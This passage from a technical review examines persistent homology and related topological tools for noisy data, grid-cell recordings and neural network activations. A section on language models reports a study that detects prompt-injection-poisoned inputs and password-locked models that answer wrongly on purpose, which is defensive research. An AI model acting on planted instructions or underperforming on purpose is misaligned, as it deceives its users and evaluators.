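Noise increases the squared distance between two points by about 2Dσ² on average, whether they are neighbours or on opposite sides of the circle. With σ = 0.25 and D = 50, two points that would coincide without noise end up about 2.5 apart, and two opposite points about 3.2 apart. In 768 dimensions, these distances are about 9.8 and 10.0. Distances there vary randomly by about 0.25 from pair to pair, which is more than the difference between the closest and farthest points on the circle. The loop is still present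 in the data, but straight-line distances barely reflect it.

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) tested this in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* by sampling 1,000 points from each of five known shapes, placing them in up to 50 dimensions and adding noise with standard deviation σ. Their score for a single loop was the gap between the longest and second-longest bars, divided by the longest. They set the score to zero when every bar's death was less than 1.25 times its birth. For a circle in 50 dimensions, the score computed from straight-line distances fell to zero at σ of about 0.2. At σ = 0.25, these distances failed to detect the loop in about 30 or more dimensions.

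They compared remedies that replace the distance used to compute the barcode. Two existing distances designed to handle outliers, Fermat distance and distance-to-measure, did not help on the noisy circle. This makes sense, because a few stray points in the middle of the circle are not the problem in high dimensions. The best results came from connecting each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring distance by random walks on the resulting graph. One such measure, effective resistance, is small when many routes link two points, so a single false edge across the circle has little effect on it. The same edge can ruin shortest-path distance.

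Effective resistance and the related diffusion distance recovered the circle at noise levels where straight-line distance failed, and they did not produce false loops on a sphere, the null control. On a torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance was no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance was worse, but both improved with denser sampling. Damrich and colleagues also used six datasets of gene activity in single cells, which were expected on biological grounds to contain one or two cycles. Effective resistance and diffusion distance again scored highest. Projections to two dimensions with the visualization methods t-SNE and UMAP also found the circle, but a two-dimensional projection cannot contain a cavity. Normalized principal component analysis performed worse and requires the analyst to know the true dimension.

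These results are encouraging, but for each distance the authors reported the best of several settings on each dataset, which requires knowing the correct answer. They have no proof that the remedy works, and they suggested applying it to neural network activations but did not test this. Activations also differ from the benchmark, where the noise is independent. In activations, a circle for days of the week is probably hidden by other information the network stores about the text, which can have holes of its own. The review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that the choice of distance, denoising or dimension reduction often determines the result, so a study that reports a barcode should also report these choices and what happens when they change.

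### What a layer can do to a hole

A layer can change the holes in a shape only by tearing or gluing the shape. Layers are continuous, so they do not tear. If a continuous map also sends different points to different points, and the shape is compact (closed and bounded), the image has the same Betti numbers as the original. Multiplication by an invertible matrix is such a map, and so is a layer that applies an invertible matrix and then tanh, a smooth increasing function, to each coordinate.

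A matrix that loses rank can glue points together. For example, projecting a circle onto a line gives a segment, which has no loop. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can also glue points together, but its effect on a shape depends on where the shape lies. If the bias shifts a circle so that all its first coordinates are negative, ReLU flattens it onto the second axis and destroys the loop. If the circle is centred at the origin, the loop survives as the outline of a quarter disc. The upper right quarter of the circle stays where it is, the two neighbouring quarters collapse onto the axes, and the lower left quarter collapses to the origin.

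ReLU can also create a loop. Removing the lower left quarter of that circle leaves an open arc, which has no loop. ReLU sends both ends of the arc to the origin, so the image is the same closed outline as before. A layer wide enough to compute both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for every coordinate x glues no points together, because x is the difference of the two.

A ReLU network divides its input space into convex regions and applies an affine map on each. In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) determines which inputs the network maps to the same point. He proves that if each region's intersection with the input manifold is convex, the representation has the same homology as the manifold with those inputs glued together. Betti numbers can therefore be computed without choosing a distance. So far, Beshkov has compared the method with persistent homology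 on toy datasets.

Barcodes can change even when a map glues no points together. If an invertible matrix shrinks one axis of a circle by a factor of 100, the image is a thin ellipse that still has one loop, but its bar is so short that noise could easily hide it. This matters for the claim by Naitzat and colleagues that successive layers simplify the topology of data. If every layer of a network is injective, the true Betti numbers cannot fall, so a falling count in the barcodes would reflect a change in distances.

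### A feedforward network as a sheaf

In *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations*, Bosca and Ghrist (2026) build a cellular sheaf from any feedforward ReLU network. The sheaf's graph is a path with one node for each intermediate result and one edge for each step of the computation, and the restriction maps contain the weights. An assignment of vectors to the nodes agrees on every edge exactly when each vector after the first is what the network would compute from the one before.

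A network with one number per layer is enough to see how this works. Let the input be x = 2. The first step computes z = 3x − 1, the second applies ReLU to get a, and the third computes y = −2a. The disagreements on the three edges are

z − (3x − 1), a − rz, y + 2a,

where r is 1 if z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. We hold x fixed and let z, a and y vary. For a fixed r, the part of the coboundary that acts on the free numbers is a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0), (−r, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1).

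This matrix is triangular because each step uses only the result of the step before. It has ones on the diagonal because each edge compares its later node through the identity map. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so here it is 1. The weights appear only below the diagonal, so they don't affect the determinant. Bosca and Ghrist prove that the determinant is 1 for any number of layers, any widths, any weights and any pattern of active neurons.

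A matrix with determinant 1 is invertible, and two things follow. The cohomology relative to the input, which uses the same definitions as before but only the free nodes, is zero in both degrees. There is also exactly one way to fill in the free nodes without any disagreement. This is the harmonic extension of the input, meaning the assignment with the lowest disagreement energy for the given fixed values. Solving the equations from top to bottom gives z = 5, a = 5 and y = −10, which is the ordinary forward pass. (With r = 0 they would give a = 0 and y = 0, but r = 0 contradicts z = 5. Only one pattern of active neurons is consistent with a given input, except when z is exactly zero, where both patterns give the same values.)

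The cohomology therefore vanishes because of the path, whatever the network has learned. It vanishes for a trained network, a random one and one trained on shuffled labels. Leaving the input free does not make the cohomology depend on training, because H1 is still zero and the dimension of H0 is the number of input values we had held fixed.

Bosca and Ghrist instead measure the energy on each edge and the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. For the first measurement, they fix the input, fix the output at the correct answer, and let the intermediate values settle. If the correct answer in our example is −1 and not −10, the energy is lowest at z = 3 and a = 1. The disagreements are then −2, −2 and 1, with a total energy of 9. Fixing the output makes H1 one-dimensional, because there are now three edges and only two free numbers. That dimension is again the same for all weights, but the distribution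 of energy across the edges depends on the weights. Here the first two edges each have four ninths of the energy.

The total energy is harder to interpret. In the example, it equals the squared prediction error, 81, divided by 9, a factor that depends on the weights. In one comparison, a network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent had a total energy of 0.0003, while one trained by the paper's own sheaf method had 0.0035. Gradient descent also predicted better on every regression task tested, which could explain its lower total even if the networks' internal structure did not differ.

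The smallest eigenvalue, or spectral gap, determines how fast the values settle. It can vary even though the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, is fixed. With two free nodes and a weight of 1 between them, the eigenvalues are 0.38 and 2.62. With a weight of 10 they are 0.0098 and 102, and the product is 1 in both cases. Before training, the median gap was 0.22 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.06 for one with two and 0.03 for one with three. During training it fell quickly and then levelled off while the loss continued to improve. The gap can thus differ between a trained and a random network, but networks that compute the same function can also have different gaps. For example, doubling the weights and bias into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it keeps the output the same for every input but generally changes the eigenvalues.

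All these experiments used synthetic data with two input coordinates and at most 30 neurons per hidden layer. Bosca and Ghrist note that skip connections, which carry a result past one or more layers, add edges without adding free values. The determinant argument then no longer applies, and H1 is positive by the counting identity, but again for every choice of weights.

### Predictive coding and feedback loops

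A network with feedback is different because the predictions around a loop can be inconsistent. *Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks* (Seely, 2025) studies linear networks that learn by predictive coding. This method fixes the input and the desired output, then lets the activations in between settle to minimize the total squared prediction error over all edges. Each weight then changes according to the error on its own edge. The total error is the disagreement energy of a sheaf, and the fixed values supply edge data that can have a nonzero class in H1. The error that remains after settling is the harmonic part of those data.

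Consider a chain from x through h₁ and h₂ to y, with every weight equal to 1 and the task of reproducing x = 1 as y = 1. The chain already does this perfectly. Now add a feedback edge that predicts h₁ as f times h₂. If f = 1, all values can be 1 and no error remains. If f = −1, a signal that travels once around the loop returns with its sign reversed, and the errors are

h₁ − 1, h₂ − h₁, 1 − h₂, h₁ + h₂.

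The sum of the squared errors is smallest when h₁ and h₂ are both 1/3. The forward weights were already correct, but the remaining errors are −2/3, 0, 2/3 and 2/3, and the first update lowers the weight from x to h₁.

Without feedback, a nonzero class in this setting means that the output is wrong, but with contradictory feedback the class can be nonzero even when the forward computation is right. The dimension of H1 does not distinguish between the two kinds of feedback, since it is 2 for both f = 1 and f = −1 (there are four edges and two free values). On the loop between h₁ and h₂ alone, the dimension is larger for harmonious feedback than for contradictory feedback, as it was on the triangle with two sets of maps. The useful information is in the particular class and how its harmonic part is spread over the edges.

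Seely uses this to predict where learning will stall. The change in a weight is proportional to the error on its edge times the activation at the edge's source, so a weight learns only if both are nonzero. In a 10-node network with feedback between neighbouring layers, Seely set the weights so that each loop rotated a signal by an angle θ. At θ = 0, errors and activations were spread across the network and all weights received strong updates. At θ = π, where each loop reverses the signal, the errors concentrated on edges near the two ends of the network. Activations at the nodes next to those edges were close to zero, so the weights there hardly changed.

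The task was again to reproduce the input, and all weight matrices were orthonormal, so the size of the weights could not explain the differences. After 1,000 training steps, only networks with θ below 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) had reached a validation error of 0.001. In a second experiment, where every internal node fed into every other, only networks of up to five nodes reached that error. Seely adds that training can succeed at some larger angles with other learning rates. Even in loops without contradiction, activations can take longer to settle.

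## Experiments where the right shape is known in advance

A barcode is easier to judge when theory or the design of the experiment determines the correct Betti numbers in advance. The best example comes from rat brains. Studies of artificial networks have taken the same approach, usually with weaker controls.

### The torus in grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of the points of a hexagonal pattern across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and the patterns within a module have the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. If the animal moves by one step of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its earlier activity. The module's distinct states therefore correspond to positions in a single rhombus whose opposite sides are glued together, which is a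 torus, with Betti numbers 1, 2, 1.

Continuous attractor models predict the same torus for a different reason. In these models, the connections between cells allow only a two-dimensional family of joint activity patterns, regardless of their input. The torus should therefore persist during sleep, when the animal gets no information about its position.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats. They found six modules, each with 65 to 149 cells after they excluded cells that also respond to head direction. Every 50 milliseconds, they took the firing rates of a module's cells as a vector. They kept the 15,000 vectors with the highest average activity and projected them onto the six directions of greatest variance. They then selected 1,200 points from dense neighbourhoods and computed a barcode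 with Ripser.

In an open arena, each of the six modules had one long bar for pieces, two for loops and one for a cavity. As a null control, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount and repeated the whole analysis, 1,000 times in total. This preserves each cell's own firing pattern but disrupts the coordination between cells. The long bars in the real data were longer than any bar of the same dimension in the shifted data. Gardner and colleagues call this criterion a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are still not well established. Their analyses of simulated attractor networks and ideal tori also showed that a few extra short bars are normal for a torus.

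They computed the barcodes over a field with 47 elements, so the Betti numbers could distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle. The two shapes have the same Betti numbers over a field where 1 + 1 = 0.

### From a cohomology class to a position

Persistent cohomology produces the usual barcode and also assigns numbers to edges for each loop. Gardner and colleagues used these numbers to give every data point an angle. The method relies on a theorem that each class in first cohomology with integer coefficients corresponds to a map from the space to a circle, up to continuous deformation.

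For example, if six points are joined in a ring, the loop's class can be represented by the number 1 on one edge and 0 on the other five, where 1 stands for a full turn. A least-squares fit spreads the turn evenly, with one sixth on each edge. This even assignment is the harmonic part of the original one. Each point is then a sixth of a turn further along than the one before, so the six angles are 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees.

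The method gives one angle for each of the two long loop bars, and together the angles specify a position on the torus. Gardner and colleagues plotted the angles against the rat's location and found that the two angles increased along directions 60 degrees apart, as a hexagonal pattern requires.

The researchers then tested whether position on the torus explains a cell's firing better than the rat's position on the floor. To avoid circular reasoning, they left the tested cell out when they computed the angles and took the torus coordinates from a different environment. Each spike carried more information about torus position than about floor position in five of the six modules in the arena, and in four of the six on a wheel-shaped track. This is stronger evidence than the barcode alone, because the coordinates derived from the topology predict the firing of cells that were not used to construct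 them.

The torus was also present in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Cells kept their relative positions on it. The average correlation between their activity maps in the arena and in sleep was at least 0.80, compared with about 0.01 for shuffled cells. One module had no torus in either sleep state, possibly because it had only 72 cells. Another had none in slow-wave sleep until the researchers restricted the analysis to the 69 cells that fire in bursts. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that networks without attractor connections can also produce a torus, but they argue for an attractor because the torus persists across environments and sleep.

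*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also describes the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. The mice moved in only one dimension, so a two-dimensional surface in their neural activity could not simply be a copy of their path.

### How robust is the grid-cell torus?

*The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) reanalyzed the rat data and replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores from 0 to 1, one for loops and one for cavities. Each score compares a barcode with an idealized version in which only the expected bars are long. Most recordings scored between 0.62 and 0.86 on both, but the module with no torus in sleep scored only 0.34 for the cavity, although its barcode in the arena had passed the shuffle test.

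Di Sarra and colleagues also shifted each spike by a random amount of time. The torus disappeared once the typical shift exceeded a threshold, which ranged from about 100 to 480 milliseconds depending on the module, but the hexagonal firing maps of the individual cells hardly changed. The torus in these data therefore depends on the relative timing of spikes, not only on the regularity of the maps.

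To see what timing might contribute, they simulated 75 cells with hexagonal maps and no connections between them. When shared oscillations at 4 and 8 cycles per second modulated the firing rates, the barcodes resembled those of the real data. Without oscillations, the resemblance was much weaker. This means a torus can appear in the open arena without an attractor, which makes the sleep recordings more important.

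The result also depended on using the most active moments. With randomly chosen moments, the torus scores of the real data dropped sharply, so the claim is limited to moments of high activity. The torus is not an artefact of this selection, since the shuffled data went through the same selection.

### Classifiers that simplify their input

For artificial networks, the best-known experiment of this type is from 2020. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, built three datasets, each with two classes of known shape:

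| Dataset | Betti numbers of the first class | Betti numbers of the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Nine discs that fill the holes of a larger disc | 9, 0 | 1, 9 |
| Nine pairs of interlocked solid rings | 9, 9, 0 | 9, 9, 0 |
| Nine hollow spheres, each around a ball and inside a larger hollow sphere | 9, 0, 9 | 18, 0, 9 |

They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks made no errors on the training data and almost none on new data. They computed Betti numbers for each class at every layer, from samples of 2,600 to 11,250 points. To make layers comparable, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points by the number of links separating them. They chose the number of neighbours and the scale so that the computed Betti numbers of the input were correct, and used the same settings for all later layers.

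The Betti numbers fell as the data passed through the layers, nearly always to those of a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, and the loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the simplification happened in the last few layers.

Training almost guarantees the endpoint, because a classifier that puts one class close to 0 and the other close to 1 has already collapsed each class into a cluster. The informative part is how the Betti numbers change along the way. They fall even in the tanh networks, which Naitzat and colleagues treat as one-to-one maps that preserve Betti numbers. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall to rounding errors, but a change in distances could also explain it. If two discs move so close together that a point's nearest neighbours include points from the other disc, the graph joins them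 and the number of pieces drops by one. Settings that are correct for the input may be wrong after a layer has stretched some regions and squeezed others.

The results on real data also depend on scale. For images of the handwritten digit 0, the sum of the first three Betti numbers at the smallest of three scales fell from 525 to 1 within six ReLU layers. With tanh, it was still 9 after ten layers. At the largest scale, the sum was already 1, the lowest possible value, at the input.

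Naitzat and colleagues propose that ReLU works better than tanh because it changes topology faster. Their experiments on synthetic data cannot test this, because they included only networks with near-perfect accuracy, so the networks that simplified the data faster were no better at the task. The main comparisons were between trained networks of different designs, so they also do not show how much an untrained network would simplify the data.

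Later studies did not settle the matter. Paluzo-Hidalgo reports that Suresh and colleagues also found that Betti numbers decrease with depth. Wheeler and colleagues found the opposite, but Ballester and colleagues point out that Wheeler's group did not use Betti numbers directly. The two studies therefore measured different quantities.

Counting holes separately at each layer also does not track individual holes. If two successive layers each have one loop, the second loop may be the image of the first, or the first may have closed while another opened. Paluzo-Hidalgo addresses this with a simplicial tower, which is a sequence of complexes, one per layer, connected by maps that follow the network's computation. One can then record the layers at which a particular hole appears and disappears. Paluzo-Hidalgo tried the method on synthetic and medical data and used it to identify redundant layers.

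### Linked rings, which Betti numbers cannot detect

Two interlocked rings have the same Betti numbers as two separate rings. The linking number distinguishes them by counting how many times one closed curve winds through the other. It is 1 or −1 for two simply interlocked rings, depending on the directions chosen along them, and 0 for separate ones. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, prove that a feedforward ReLU network with three neurons per layer cannot perfectly classify points on two interlocked rings, however many layers it has.

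To separate the rings with a plane, the network would have to bring their linking number to 0. An invertible linear layer can change only the sign of the linking number. A linear layer that reduces the dimension makes the rings collide, meaning that it sends a point from each ring to the same place, and later layers cannot separate those points. ReLU either preserves the linking number or causes a collision.

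For example, let the first ring be the unit circle at height 0. The second ring stands upright and passes through height 0 at the centre of the first ring and at a point outside it. If we apply ReLU to the height, the lower half of the second ring flattens into a straight segment that intersects the first ring. If we take the absolute value of the height instead, the lower half folds up onto the upper half, leaving an arc that does not touch the first ring, and the linking number is 0.

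The same impossibility holds for tanh and every other continuous activation function that never reverses direction. A network can avoid it by folding, for instance by using a skip connection to compute x + 2 ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x. Ren and Lim show that attention, activation functions that reverse direction, and extra width also make unlinking possible. The 2020 networks that separated interlocked rings had this extra width, with 15 or 25 neurons per layer.

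Here topology does explain performance, because a property of the data determines which designs must fail. In experiments on linked rings and spheres, the restricted designs reached an accuracy ceiling. Ren and Lim also estimated linking between classes of CIFAR-10 images and found that more strongly linked pairs tended to be harder for these designs to separate. This is only a correlation, and resemblance between classes could cause both the difficulty and the higher linking estimates.

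### Modular addition: a disc or a torus

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. Like weekdays, these numbers form a cycle, so a circle is a natural way to represent them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular token embeddings as a robust pattern across studies of this task. It is less clear what shape the pairs (a, b) form after the network combines their embeddings.

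Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, derive the answer from a formula that earlier work had found to fit neurons in the first layer. Networks represent the numbers at several frequencies, and each neuron responds mainly to one of them. Write θ_a and θ_b for the angles that represent a and b at that frequency. Before its activation function, a neuron computes

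cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed phases that differ between neurons. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the formula expands to

cos φ (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θ_a + sin θ_b).

All neurons then depend on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle. Such sums fill a disc, with Betti numbers 1, 0, 0. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons depend on the sines and cosines of both angles separately, and the pairs form a torus, with Betti numbers 1, 2, 1. Neither shape is the circle predicted by an earlier interpretation called the Clock, in which attention computes the angle of a + b directly.

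Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the prediction with n = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs. They grouped neurons by frequency and applied principal component analysis to each group. In a network that adds the two embeddings and in two transformers, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and showed a disc. One of the transformers was a model its creators had presented as an example of the Clock. In a network that receives the embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

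For the network that adds the embeddings, the disc follows almost directly from the design, since each neuron treats a and b identically. The result for the supposed Clock transformer is more informative, because its attention is learned. The torus shows that the procedure does not produce a disc for every network.

In this case we can learn something about the computation from the geometry. The sum of the two points on the circle has length 2|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. At frequency 1, the length is 2 when a = b but only about 0.05 when a and b are 29 apart, so the signal for a + b is much weaker for such pairs. Consistent with this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observed the strongest activations where a and b are close. This pattern follows from the formula for the disc, and we would not have predicted it from the Betti numbers alone.

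### A latent space built to be a torus or a Klein bottle

*CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes topology in the training objective. It studies systems in which smooth motion alternates with sudden jumps. In one example, a point moves across a square at constant velocity. When it reaches the right edge it reappears at the left, and when it reaches the top it reappears at the bottom. If we glue each edge to the one where the point reappears, the motion becomes continuous and the square becomes a torus. If the jump from top to bottom also swaps left and right, the gluing produces a Klein bottle.

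The network maps each state to a point in a four-dimensional latent space and learns to predict the motion there. One term of the training loss pulls together the states just before and just after a jump, which the method detects as an unusually large change in state. The network isn't given the surface it should form, but the loss rewards the gluing that produces it.

After training, Teng and colleagues read the Betti numbers off persistence diagrams and report 1, 2, 1 for the torus and 1, 1, 0 for the Klein bottle. They include no null control and do not state which field they used. The Klein bottle's Betti numbers depend on the field because it has torsion. *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) notes that Betti numbers do not capture torsion.

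| Shape | Betti numbers where 1 + 1 = 0 | Betti numbers over 47 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Klein bottle | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Square with only one pair of edges glued | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Sphere with two loops attached | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Disc | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The reported Betti numbers 1, 1, 0 fit a Klein bottle only over a field where 1 + 1 is not 0. Even over such a field, they would fit a network that had glued one pair of edges and missed the other. Computing the barcode over both kinds of field would distinguish the two cases, since only the Klein bottle's numbers change. A third system, a bouncing ball, has expected Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, but the unglued state space has the same numbers, so that match does not test the gluing.

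The method predicted motion well. On the torus its mean squared error was 0.0165, compared with 0.0817 for the best alternative, and on the Klein bottle it was 0.0237, compared with 0.0627. Removing the gluing term raised the errors to 0.0461 and 0.0402. A term that limits geometric distortion mattered more, since removing it raised the errors to 0.0911 and 0.0951.

Varying the latent dimension provides another test, because a torus fits into three dimensions without crossing itself, but a Klein bottle needs four. Reducing the latent space from four dimensions to three multiplied the error by 4.3 for the Klein bottle, but also by 2.6 for the torus, which still fits. Eight dimensions gave lower errors than four for both surfaces, although four are enough for either, so extra dimensions evidently help for reasons other than topology. Teng and colleagues show persistence diagrams only for the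 complete method, so it is unknown whether the versions with higher errors had the wrong shape.

### What it took to confirm a shape

In these experiments, the correct Betti numbers were necessary but not sufficient to identify a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, a simulation study, states when homology determines a closed surface. The space must be two-dimensional around every point, have no boundary or singularities, and be orientable, meaning that clockwise can be defined consistently across it. A sphere with two loops attached has the same Betti numbers as a torus but violates the first condition. The two decoded angles could not vary independently on that shape. They did vary independently in the rat recordings as the animal moved around the arena, so the decoding ruled out that shape, which the barcode could not do.

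Only the grid-cell study combined a numerical prediction, a null control, coordinates that predicted the firing of cells left out of the decoding, and a condition (sleep) for which competing explanations made different predictions. It still needed dozens of cells per module and a particular selection of time points. The modular-addition study could rely less on barcodes because it had an exact formula for the expected shape. For the classifiers and *CHyLL*, the most useful missing controls are easy to run. They are the same measurements on untrained networks and on networks trained without the gluing term.

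## Measuring holes in the activations of trained models

Nobody knows which Betti numbers to expect from a language model's activations on ordinary text. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 instead compared barcodes between inputs, layers or stages of training. But a barcode also depends on the distances between points and the number of directions in which they spread, which researchers can measure without topology. The question is whether barcodes provide any information that simpler measurements don't.

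### The pipeline, from activations to a classifier

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, ran the largest of these studies, on six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In their main dataset, a model receives a user's request together with a retrieved document. Some documents are clean, while others contain hidden instructions from an attacker, which makes the input "poisoned". For each of five layers, the researchers proceeded as follows:

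1. Record the activation at the last token of every input.
2. Draw 64 random subsamples of 4,096 clean activations and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones.
3. Compute the Vietoris-Rips barcode of each subsample for pieces and loops, using straight-line distance.
4. Reduce each barcode to 41 statistics, such as the mean death of the pieces, the number of loops and the quartiles of the loops' births, deaths and lengths.
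5. Drop statistics that correlate strongly with one already kept. For the model Mistral 7B, this left between four and nine per layer.
6. Train a logistic regression (a simple classifier that weighs the statistics) on 70% of the subsamples, and test it on the rest.

The classifier made no errors on the test subsamples in any model or at any of the five layers. In poisoned clouds, the pieces typically merged later, and there were fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression, although the poisoned clouds are more spread out.

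### Why perfect accuracy is weak evidence here

Linear classifiers do almost as well on single activations. For Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis separated 1,000 clean from 1,000 poisoned activations with 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the other four. Fay and colleagues acknowledge this and say their real interest is interpreting the difference.

The barcode method also has an easier task, because it classifies 4,096 activations from the same class together. Suppose the classes' means on some measurement differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. Classifying from a single activation would then be 52% accurate, while classifying from the average of 4,096 independent activations would be 99.9% accurate, because averaging divides the standard deviation by 64.

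The subsamples also overlap. Sixty-four subsamples of 4,096 add up to 262,144 activations, but the whole dataset has only about 62,000 examples, so many activations appear in both training and testing. This is probably not the main reason for the perfect scores, since 30 subsamples of 100 activations per class were enough to get them at the middle and last layers of Mistral. The activations for the two kinds of input clearly differ, but they may not differ in shape.

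### Spacing or loops?

The most informative statistic was the mean death of the pieces, which ranked first at every layer of Mistral. Single-linkage clustering connects the points of a cloud one link at a time, always with the shortest link that joins two separate pieces. The lengths of these links are the deaths of the pieces, so their mean is an average spacing. If every poisoned activation were a clean one multiplied by 1.1, this spacing would rise by 10%, and a classifier could tell the clouds apart even though they had the same shape.

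Fay and colleagues report no comparison with the mean distance between points or the mean vector length in the same clouds. A result in their appendix suggests that simple averages might work too. They took the change that each document made to the activation and computed the mean cosine distance between these changes. In the deeper layers, this distance was typically larger for poisoned documents.

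They also computed the ratio of the variance in the leading direction to the variance in all other directions among each point's 30 nearest neighbours. This ratio also differed between the classes. Random halves of the same data should not differ. Halves of the clean data did not, but halves of a mixed pool differed systematically, so this result needs checking.

A difference in the number of loops is more likely to reflect a difference in shape, because the number does not change when all distances grow by the same factor. Poisoned clouds had fewer loops in four of the six models. In Phi-3-mini the pattern reversed at the last layer, and in Llama 3 70B it had no consistent direction. Even a consistent drop would be hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the activations vary in fewer directions, which the covariance matrix would show directly. Points on a line never produce a loop,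 while random points in many dimensions produce hundreds. Fay and colleagues also note that the statistics for pieces and loops correlate strongly, so we cannot tell which accounts for the classifier's success.

### Further tests of the same signature

Fay and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, there were fewer loops in nine of ten combinations of model and layer, in line with the main result. The spacing was less consistent, with loops appearing later without the password at the last layer of Llama 3 8B but much earlier at the last layer of Mistral. The password also changes the text the model reads, as the hidden instructions do in the main dataset. Adding harmless text of similar length would help separate the effect of an attack from the effect of extra words.

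Another test used attacks that people had designed to evade detection, and computed one barcode per class at layer 16 of Mistral. The clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had 4, but the attack cloud was also smaller, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops. Each distinct point contributes one bar for pieces, and the clean barcode had 64 of these bars while the attack barcode had 50. The mean death of the pieces was lower for the attack cloud (51.7, compared with 55.4 for the clean cloud), contrary to expectation, although the median was higher (58.9, compared with 56.1).

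These loops were also short-lived. In the clean cloud, their median birth was 69.4 and their median death was 71.6, about 3% later, whereas Damrich and colleagues required a gap of 25% for at least one loop.

The paper's best-controlled result concerns single prompts. For each of 2,000 prompts, Fay and colleagues plotted every neuron as a point in the plane, using its values at two consecutive layers as coordinates. In Mistral, the total length of the loop bars was higher for clean prompts in early layers and for poisoned prompts in deeper ones. In Phi-3-mini, it was higher for clean prompts throughout.

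When the researchers randomly permuted the neurons in Mistral, the difference between the classes disappeared. The effect therefore depends on which values belong to the same neuron. But permutation also destroys the ordinary correlation between the two layers, so a correlation coefficient might show the same difference.

### Barcodes during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues used a similar set of 41 statistics to follow four models through fine-tuning on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both. They split their 750 test prompts by type into three groups of 250, treated the activations for each group as a point cloud, and drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 activations from each cloud. They measured change by comparing the loop barcodes of successive checkpoints using the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the bars and combines the distances between paired bars.

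The loops changed fastest early in training. The rate of change peaked around step 20 in Gemma-3-1B and by step 10 in the two larger models. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective, significantly more of the change occurred in the first third of training than when the checkpoints were randomly reordered.

The same early burst appeared in three simpler measurements of the clouds: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between its points. In Gemma, the centre's movement and the total variance fell back to their floor by about step 35, while the loop barcodes kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology tracks a reorganization that these statistics miss.

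Another possible explanation is that opposite changes cancel in an average. If half of the distances grow by 1% and the other half shrink by 1%, the mean distance can stay the same, but the bars still move. The average size of the change in individual distances would be a fairer baseline.

As a control, the paper also includes an isotropic Gaussian cloud (random points with equal variance in every direction) of the same size and dimension. It gave about 238 loops, none of which reflects structure. The entropy of its piece bars was about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. An entropy of 5.07 is also the maximum for the 159 finite bars that 160 points give, so the bars have nearly equal lengths, as is typical of noise in high dimensions.

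Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the three training objectives have distinguishable effects. Some loop statistics differed between objectives by one to two standard deviations, which is a large difference. But the comparisons over the full course of training used only one run per objective, so chance variation between runs could also explain the differences in those comparisons.

Malhotra and colleagues repeated the early phase for three of the models, with three random seeds per objective, and tested whether the objective separated the nine runs. It did not, with p-values from 0.92 to 0.998, meaning that most other ways of sorting the runs into groups of three separated them more. The researchers also show that treating overlapping subsamples as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance. The same caution applies to the subsamples in the study of poisoned inputs.

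The connection between barcodes and behaviour is tentative. The three base models kept refusing about 2–3% of harmful requests while their barcodes changed. Their next-token probabilities, a finer measure of behaviour, did change during training. That change peaked at the same checkpoint as the barcodes in four of nine cases and one checkpoint later in the other five.

### Loops that last across layers

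An earlier study, *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024), avoided the problem of scale. At each layer, it connected each prompt to the four prompts with the nearest activations, then filled in triangles and tetrahedra whose edges were all present. The resulting complex stays the same when all activations are multiplied by the same number.

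They then applied zigzag persistence, which follows holes through a sequence of complexes that can lose pieces as well as gain them. To get from layer 5 to layer 6, for example, the method goes through the part the two complexes share. A loop continues if this shared part contains it and neither layer fills it in. The bars measure how many layers a loop lasts, not a range of distances.

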